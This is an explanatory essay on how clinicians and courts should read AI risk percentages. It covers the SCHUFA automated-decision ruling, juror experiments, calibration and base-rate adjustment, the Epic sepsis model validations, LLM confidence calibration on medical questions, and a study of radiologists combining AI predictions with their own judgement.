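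SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to explain its assessment. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

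The Court held that producing the probability was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe the woman the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

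Suppose an outside company sends a hospital each patient's predicted chance of surviving a transplant, and the surgeons turn down almost everyone below 40%. By the Court's reasoning, the company's calculation could itself be the decision, even if a surgeon signs every refusal and the label calls the score an adjunct. The company would then need one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for health data. A patient who had given that consent could demand that a human reconsider the case. The company would have a much better defence if the surgeons regularly accepted patients below 40% for reasons of their own.

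The judgment concerned credit, and judges might see a surgeon who has examined the patient differently from a bank clerk with a score on the screen. But the judgment's test depends on how people actually use the number, whereas the FDA's criteria depend on how the tool's maker intends them to use it. The judgment's test is therefore closer to the distinction between adjunctive and standalone use that matters to the patient.

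### Do jurors blame doctors who overrule AI?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI tool may worry about how her decision will look in court. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI tool had also missed the abnormality, and some that the tool had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

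In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and 56% when there was no AI. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79%, 64% and 65%. Overruling a correct AI result therefore made the radiologist look worse, while agreeing with a mistaken one did not clearly protect her compared with using no AI.

Some participants also learned how often the tool's positive results were wrong. In the brain bleed case, this cut support for the patient from about 73% to 49% when the AI had found the bleed. In the cancer case, support fell by only about six percentage points, which could have been chance.

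Jurors have good reason to want this information. Most of the lesions that DermaSensor flagged in its main trial were benign, so a doctor who overruled a randomly chosen flag would usually have been right. But patients whose doctors overrule a false alarm have no reason to sue, so a jury sees only a case in which the flag was correct and may not realise how many other flags were wrong.

A doctor who fears such a lawsuit might refer every patient the device flags, using its positive results as decisions despite the label. The experiment doesn't show how often doctors do this, or how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a wrong AI result. Real verdicts may also differ because the participants read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors.

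*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an older experiment on treatment, in which about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. Both experiments suggest that a doctor cannot count on credit for independent judgement when the patient has been harmed.

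### Does a duty of oversight make patients safer?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people work with automated advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice. Relying on that oversight therefore creates false confidence, makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong.

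This argument has some force in medicine. Suppose a hospital buys a poorly calibrated risk score and gives its doctors eight minutes per patient. The maker has warned against overreliance, and the hospital can say the doctor was responsible. If a patient is harmed, the doctor is the easiest person to sue, although she chose neither the software nor the schedule. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, similarly complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once a human is checking it.

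But Green was writing about government decisions, such as those on welfare or criminal justice, and a doctor may have more to contribute than an official with a case file. She can examine the patient, repeat a test, and learn about an illness or a preference that the software has no record of. Oversight also lets someone correct an obvious error, such as a score calculated from another patient's blood test. Removing the duty of oversight would leave the patient with the same weak tool and no clinician to check it.

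Green instead wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, before a public review decides whether they may go ahead. The FDA's 2026 order on skin-lesion devices partly meets this standard by requiring makers to show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it. Neither criterion 4 nor Article 14 expressly requires such a comparison. Both aim to make oversight possible, and Green's objection applies to them much more strongly than to the skin-lesion order. A hospital could gather some of the missing evidence itself by checking how often its doctors depart from a score and whether patients do better in those cases.

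## What does an algorithm's percentage say about one patient?

Suppose a risk model gives a man an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* (2014) explains that the figure describes people like him. Of 100 people with the same risk factors, about 11 will develop the disease, though the paper notes that in another 100 it might be 10 or 12. Chance alone could easily make the number anything from 5 to 17.

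"People like him" are people with the same values for the features the model uses. If the model doesn't use family history, the 100 people include some whose fathers died of a heart attack at 45 and others whose fathers lived to 95. The paper says that the man himself does not have an 11% chance. That seems too strict, because a doctor who has only the same facts has no better estimate for him. But if she learns that his father died at 45, then 11% is probably too low, and she has to combine the family history with the model's estimate.

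The same patient also belongs to several groups with different rates. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. It occurred in 2.9% of all visits, 2.4% of visits by women, 1.7% of visits by Hispanic patients and 10.0% of visits in which the emergency department admitted the patient. All four rates apply to a Hispanic woman admitted from the emergency department. The rate among patients who share all three features would be the most useful for her, and a model with dozens of inputs is meant to estimate the rate for a much narrower group. But narrower groups include fewer past patients from which to estimate a rate.

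The percentage also depends on how the developers defined the outcome. The 2.9% figure uses a definition common in research. Under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting rules, only 1.2% of the same visits involved sepsis.

### How researchers check the percentages

Nobody can check a single prediction of 11%, because the man either develops the disease or doesn't, so researchers compare many predictions with what happened. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of this check, each stricter than the last.

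The easiest test is to compare the model's average prediction with the observed rate. If the predictions average 15% and only 10% of patients have the outcome, the model overestimates risk. A model that gave every patient 10% would pass this test but couldn't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

The next level uses two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. They come from an equation that works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen (20% is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25):

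log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the prediction

The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, for example, patients given 90% have the outcome about 80% of the time, and patients given 10% have it about 20% of the time. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in its training data. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative one means that the model overestimates risk in general. (Researchers usually calculate it separately, with the slope fixed at 1.)

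A calibration curve is more informative because it plots the observed rate against the predicted risk over the whole range. If the model is well calibrated, the curve runs close to the diagonal. A model can have a good intercept and slope even if its curve strays from the diagonal in places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a calibration curve, so a hospital where 5% of patients have the outcome would need about 4,000 patients.

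The strictest level of calibration requires the right percentage for every combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for 50 smokers whose true rate is 30% and for 50 non-smokers whose true rate is 10%. Of these 100 people, 20 have the outcome, so the calibration curve is perfect at 20% even though the prediction is wrong for both groups.

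Many studies also report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group patients with similar predictions, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points.

### Why a model can rank well and still give wrong percentages

Two models for ten-year cardiovascular risk show how much calibration can matter. In a study of two million UK patients that Van Calster and colleagues describe, NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC (a measure of discrimination, read like the C-index) of 0.776 compared with 0.771. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If doctors had treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they would have treated 206 of every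 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using NICE Framingham, compared with 110 using QRISK2.

This problem can go unnoticed because researchers often don't check for it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure.

A neural network's output is especially easy to mistake for a probability. The network calculates a raw number, *z*, which can be any size, and then often converts it with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The formula guarantees that the output is between 0 and 1, but not that it is an accurate probability. If overfitting doubled every patient's *z*, a patient whose *z* should be 2 would have a *z* of 4 and get 98% instead of 88%. The ranking of patients would stay the same.

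Developers can also distort the output on purpose. When a disease is rare, they may give ill patients extra weight during training so that these patients have enough influence on the model. If 5% of patients are ill but the ill and healthy groups count equally in training, the model learns as if half of all patients were ill, and an output of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 5%. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) reports a milder case. Its model separated children with and without pain very well, but weighted training made the higher predicted risks too extreme, and they remained so even after recalibration.

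### Adjusting for a different base rate

A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when a hospital uses it on patients with a different base rate. Suppose a model was accurate in a clinic where 20% of patients had the disease, and it gives a woman a 30% risk. She is at another clinic, where only 5% have the disease and nothing else differs. To adjust her risk, multiply the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

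Her 30% risk converts to odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The base rates convert to odds of 0.053 and 0.25, so the multiplier is 0.053 ÷ 0.25, or 0.21. Her new odds are 0.43 × 0.21, or 0.09, and her new risk is 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or about 8%.

Suppose, for example, that 12% of ill people and 7% of healthy people have test results like hers. Of 1,000 patients at the first clinic, 200 are ill and 800 are healthy, so 24 ill people and 56 healthy people have such results. Of those 80 people, 30% are ill. Of 1,000 patients at the second clinic, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy, so 6 ill people and about 66 healthy people have such results. Of those, about 8% are ill.

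This calculation, like the one for a flag's predictive value, assumes that the 12% and the 7% are the same at both clinics. Milder disease or a different test kit at the second clinic could change them.

The adjustment also fails if the base rate differs for a reason the model already accounts for. Suppose the model uses age, and the disease is rarer at the second clinic only because its patients are younger. The second clinic has fewer 60-year-olds, but the disease is just as common among them, so a 60-year-old woman with these results has the same 30% risk at either clinic. Lowering her estimate to 8% would count the effect of age twice. In practice, a model's features often explain only part of the difference in base rates between hospitals.

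Adjusting a model's predictions for the local base rate can make them much less accurate. Researchers built a model to predict blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain, using data from 18 centres in Europe and America where 31% of patients had the condition. Others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Adjusting for the base rates alone, a doctor would have multiplied everyone's odds by about 1.75. But Van Calster and colleagues report that the model already overestimated risk there, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. The intercept means the real odds were on average about a third of the predicted odds, so raising the predictions would have increased the error.

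Checking the model against a hospital's own patients' outcomes is safer. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, the hospital can change the model's intercept. This also multiplies everyone's odds by a constant, but the constant comes from local results. With enough data, the hospital can re-estimate the whole model, which improved calibration in Innsbruck. It may have to check and update the model again as treatments and referral patterns change.

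### How much one patient's risk depends on the training data

A percentage also depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Researchers can measure this by bootstrapping. They draw 500 patients at random from a data set of 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They build a new model on this sample, use it to calculate a particular patient's risk, and repeat the process thousands of times.

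In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model in this way 10,000 times. The model used eight features to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, and its data set had 500 patients, 35 of whom had died. One patient's estimated risk was 24%, but the rebuilt models gave a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%. A doctor would consider the lower figure fairly reassuring and the upper one alarming. The estimates were much more stable when the researchers built the model on 40,830 patients.

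*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) found that this instability was often considerable in simulations and case studies of both statistical and machine learning models, and that it led to miscalibration in new patients. In one simulation, where only one of the eleven features was related to the outcome, models rebuilt from small samples could give the same person almost any risk from 0 to 100%.

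Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual patients. If one model gives Ann 10% and Beth 30%, and another gives the reverse, the two may look equally good across thousands of patients. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this pattern for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The models performed similarly overall, but their predictions for individuals varied widely. A hospital comparing two such models by AUC would have little reason to prefer either, yet its choice could determine which patients get a scan.

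Allowing for this instability can change a decision. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would want a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the rebuilt models is 4.7%. They prefer the second figure because it accounts for the model's uncertainty, so he would not have the biopsy. But the two figures differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so he could reasonably choose either way.

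### What an interval around a risk covers

Some tools display an interval next to the risk. CRASH, a calculator for patients with a traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval shows how much the 59% might have differed if the developers had studied other patients from the same population.

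The interval doesn't show how certain anyone can be about what will happen to the patient. Even if a large enough training set shrank it almost to nothing, his doctors still would not know whether he would be one of the 59 in 100 with a bad outcome. The interval also doesn't account for errors that affect the whole model or errors in the patient's data. If his hospital treats brain injuries much better than the hospitals in the training data did, or a nurse enters the wrong age, a narrow interval may surround the wrong number. Riley and colleagues warn that an interval is unhelpful if the predictions are poorly calibrated.

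Researchers can calculate a different kind of interval by testing a model on new patients. In one test of a model that predicts five-year breast cancer recurrence, the interval for women with a predicted risk of 20% was about 25% to 45%. The prediction was below the interval, so the model probably underestimated these women's risk, although chance could also explain the difference. This kind of interval can reveal miscalibration, which the CRASH kind cannot, but it applies to everyone with a predicted risk of 20%, whatever their age or type of tumour.

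Intervals can also be wider for some groups of patients, particularly groups with few members in the training data. Riley and colleagues cite a study of people starting chemotherapy in which predictions were less certain for Black patients than for other groups. A tool that displays only a single percentage doesn't show this difference.

Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy at any risk in that range. A healthy 40-year-old might worry that the risk could be as high as 10% and ask for another test.

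### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released in 2018. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, and it was poorly calibrated.

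Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

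Timing was another problem. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun testing for sepsis or treating it.

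Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. It is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it dropped only slightly when the researchers ignored scores from after doctors had shown signs of recognising sepsis. But the scores meant very different things in different places:

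| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cut-off that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% |

With these cut-offs, a patient who scored 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved from one hospital to another would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant.

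At Mass General Brigham, which had also retrained the second version, Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Patients whose score reached 9 at some point had a risk of about 11%. When the researchers treated the scores as percentages, the average gap between predicted and observed risk (the expected calibration error) was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which was larger than the 2.9% base rate of sepsis. The model ranked patients best under the quality-reporting definition, with an AUC of 0.94, but its calibration error was also largest under that definition, at 0.07.

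Even the second version's AUC depends on which scores researchers count. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only the highest relevant score from each stay, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the hourly analysis, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. This analysis is closer to a doctor's experience, because she has to respond to each alert without knowing whether a higher score will follow. Dutta and colleagues found a much better AUC of 0.84 over eight hours, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

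By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### When a language model says how sure it is

A doctor can also ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and how confident it is, and the answer might be "pneumonia, 90%". A conventional classifier calculates a number for each possible diagnosis, but a chatbot's language model generates the "90%" piece by piece, like the rest of its text. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026) notes that this text may express confidence even when the model's internal probabilities are spread over several answers.

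Researchers can test the calibration of these percentages by counting how many of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions to each of six models from 2024 and 2025, then asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error (0.06), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, more than Claude did, but its calibration error was 0.094 because it was overconfident.

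The average error also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a doctor who had learned to trust a model's confidence about rashes could be misled by its confidence about vaccination policy. The measure counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an error of 0.10 doesn't imply confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does. A model that was always 80% confident and right 90% of the time would also have an error of 0.10.

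These results are fairly good, but an exam question has one correct answer among a few options, while a patient may have a disease that nobody has listed. Results are worse in studies of tasks closer to practice. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* (2026), language models assessed breast tissue for cancer. In a masked version of the test, their confidence averaged 67.6 out of 100, but they were right only about half the time and were no more confident when right than when wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), which tested older models such as GPT-4o mini on explaining radiology reports, found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy, and the models expressed high confidence in 88% of their worst errors.

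Another way to estimate a language model's confidence is to look at the probability it assigned to its answer while generating it. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that these probabilities were more accurate than the stated percentages for every model, though for GPT-4o the difference was tiny. A third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used this method and still found overconfidence in the strongest models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

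## How should a clinician combine the percentage with other evidence?

Suppose a lung specialist sees a man whose CT scan shows a small nodule. At her hospital, 10% of patients with such nodules have cancer. After considering his history, she puts his risk at 10% too. An AI tool then estimates it at 40%. Whether she should move to 40%, stay at 10% or choose a number in between depends on which facts each estimate is based on.

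### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is the share of ill people who get it divided by the share of healthy people who get it. A flag from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5.

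A percentage has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose the lung tool is well calibrated at this hospital, and 75 of every 1,000 patients with nodules get a prediction of 40%. Thirty of those 75 have cancer and 45 do not. Since 100 of the 1,000 patients have cancer and 900 do not, 30% of the patients with cancer and 5% of those without it get this prediction. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 5, or 6. Dividing the odds of the prediction (0.67) by the odds of the base rate (0.11) gives the same answer.

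If the tool's evidence is independent of the specialist's, she can multiply her own odds by 6. Her 10% is odds of 0.11, which become 0.67, or 40%. Independent means that the facts she relied on don't help predict the tool's result among patients with cancer, or among patients without cancer. That might be roughly true if she had considered only the man's history and the tool had analysed only the image.

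### Double counting

Many tools use facts the clinician has already weighed. Suppose the specialist began at the base rate of 10%. The man smokes heavily, which triples the odds and raises her estimate to 25%. But an old scan from another hospital shows that the nodule has hardly grown, which divides the odds by three and returns her estimate to 10%.

The tool's inputs include the smoking but not the old scan. Its likelihood ratio of 6 is the product of 3 for the smoking and 2 for a pattern in the image that she had not noticed. Only the pattern is new to her, so she should multiply her odds by 2, which gives odds of 0.22, or a probability of 18%. If she multiplies by 6, she counts the smoking twice and ends up at 40%.

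She would also end up at 40% if she adopted the tool's figure unchanged, because that would ignore the old scan. It is better to start from the tool's 40% and adjust only for information the tool lacks. A probability of 40% is odds of 0.67, and dividing by 3 for the old scan gives odds of 0.22, or 18% again. She doesn't need to know how much weight the tool gives to smoking, only that it takes smoking into account and that its percentages are right for patients like hers.

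When a doctor orders antibiotics because she suspects sepsis, the order can raise the score from Epic's first sepsis model. If the higher score then makes her more worried, she is treating her own suspicion as new evidence. TumorSight Risk's score overlaps only partly with the clinical factors, so an oncologist who has already considered those factors should use the adjusted hazard ratio of 2.18, not the unadjusted 2.81.

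### When is the risk high enough to act?

The difference between 18% and 40% matters only if it changes what the specialist does. Suppose she is deciding on a biopsy, which can cause bleeding or a collapsed lung. Let *H* be the harm of an unneeded biopsy, *B* the harm that a needed one prevents, and *p* the probability of cancer. A biopsy does more expected good than harm if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

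The two sides are equal when *p* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*), which is the decision threshold. If an unneeded biopsy does a quarter as much harm as a needed one prevents, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

If an unneeded biopsy causes 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 4, then performing biopsies on 100 patients with an 18% risk would prevent 72 units of harm and cause 82. For 100 patients with a 40% risk, biopsies would prevent 160 units and cause 60. Double counting would therefore lead the specialist to order a biopsy that she should not.

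In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) credit this threshold to the doctors Pauker and Kassirer, who published it in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the analysis to a doctor who could order a test first. They derived a threshold below which she should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which she should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision. For example, if the lung tool could at most multiply or divide a patient's odds by 6, it could change the biopsy decision only for patients whose risk before the test was between 4% and 60%. The range would be narrower for a test that carried risks of its own.

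Few doctors could say how many units of harm a biopsy does. Nixon and colleagues therefore turn the calculation round. They start from the probability and work out how much worse under-treatment would have to be than over-treatment to justify acting:

required ratio = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At an 18% chance of cancer, a biopsy is justified only if missing a cancer is at least 4.6 times as bad as doing an unneeded biopsy. At 40%, missing a cancer need only be 1.5 times as bad. Nixon and colleagues apply this reasoning to a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and whose chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics would be justified only if under-treating her were about 16 times as bad as over-treating her. They judged that it was not that much worse, and recommended waiting. Patients can help weigh these harms, and two patients with the same risk may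 weigh them differently.

### How well do clinicians estimate probabilities without AI?

Multiplying by the right likelihood ratio helps little if the starting estimate is badly wrong, and research from long before today's AI tools suggests that the estimate often is.

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues found that most of the doctors and medical students they questioned overestimated what a positive test result meant. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, put the same question to 61 doctors, other hospital staff and students. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Testing 1,000 people would produce about 50 false positives and 1 true positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 14 of the 61 answered correctly. The most common answer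 was 95%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, and senior doctors did little better than students.

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) used more realistic cases. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues described four patients to 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training, and asked them to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test.

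| Condition | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Much of the error came from the pre-test estimate of 5%, which was about 20 times too high. A positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 13 to 33, so someone who started at 5% and updated perfectly would reach 41% to 63%. An answer of 50% is reasonable from that starting point.

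The practitioners also made mistakes when updating their estimates. They typically treated a positive heart stress test as multiplying the odds by 21, when the evidence supports a little over 2. They typically did not change their estimate after a negative mammogram. These errors could lead to unnecessary treatment, since 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative chest X-ray. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a similar pattern among 414 family doctors in Istanbul.

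Nixon and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that a doctor who says 80% for pneumonia may be expressing how ready she is to treat it, because missing it would be much worse than prescribing unneeded antibiotics. They calculated that the answers would make sense if practitioners considered under-treatment about 16 to 21 times as bad as over-treatment, and an earlier study of pneumonia implied a similar ratio. This shows only that the explanation is possible, because the calculation assumes that the practitioners privately knew the correct probabilities. The explanation also doesn't account for the answers to the abstract question about a 1-in-1,000 disease. When Morgan and colleagues repeated that question, the median answer was again 95%.

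If Nixon and colleagues are right, doctors risk another kind of double counting. A specialist counts the harm of missing a cancer twice if she raises her estimate because she is afraid of missing one, and then compares that estimate with a threshold that already reflects the harm.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how radiologists combine an AI's percentages with their own judgement. The results first appeared in June 2023. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, so its accuracy does not show how accurate current tools are.

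The researchers asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had analysed only the X-ray.

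In one version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. In a second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. In a third, another 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The repeat readings let the researchers measure how much the AI changed a radiologist's estimate for the same patient.

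Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, and "accuracy" here means agreement with those experts. The main analysis covers two broad types of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in and around the heart.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their own predictions 18.3% closer to the AI's. Yet they became no more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4.0%. The AI improved their accuracy when it gave an abnormality a probability near zero and reduced it when it gave an intermediate probability. It also tended to help radiologists who were unsure and to mislead those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

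To explain this, the researchers added two weights to Bayes' rule:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log-odds without the AI

A perfect reasoner would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and use a likelihood ratio that reflected only what the AI added to her own evidence. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect", and it is a form of under-reliance.

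The radiologists' other error was double counting. They had looked at the same X-ray as the AI, but the model that best fitted their answers was one in which they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence.

If the lung specialist used the same weights, her odds of 0.11 would become 0.11^0.88 × 6^0.26, or 0.23, a probability of 19%. This is almost exactly right if the part of the tool's evidence that is new to her has a ratio of only 2, because giving the tool too little weight happens to offset the double counting. But if all the tool's evidence were new to her, the right answer would be 40%, and she would still say 19%.

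Underweighting the AI's predictions could not by itself have made the radiologists worse, because it would still move them in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees what looks like an obvious abnormality and expects the AI to give it 90%, but it gives only 40%. She should become less confident, because the AI's prediction is based on the same image and suggests that the signs are weaker than she thought. If she treats the prediction as independent of what she saw, she will become more confident, because 40% is well above the base rate.

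Agarwal and colleagues estimated that treating the evidence as independent would lead radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI moved radiologists' estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the experts' verdict. It moved them 9.5 points closer in the 25.1% of readings where their theory predicted a benefit, and 3.2 points further away in the rest, where their theory made no clear prediction. Across all readings, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

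This explanation is persuasive because it predicts where the harm occurs, though the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. The radiologists had seen only fifty examples of the AI's output before they began, and might have used it better with more practice.

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Adjunctive labels permit only a radiologist and the AI together, the option these results support least. But the researchers considered one abnormality at a time, and they found that a radiologist with the AI would be best for many more patients if the errors could be corrected.

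### Revisions and follow-up studies

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) first wrote that AI predictions did not uniformly help radiologists, which a reader could take to mean that they usually did. In the August 2026 version, they state more definitely that the predictions do not improve performance on average. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

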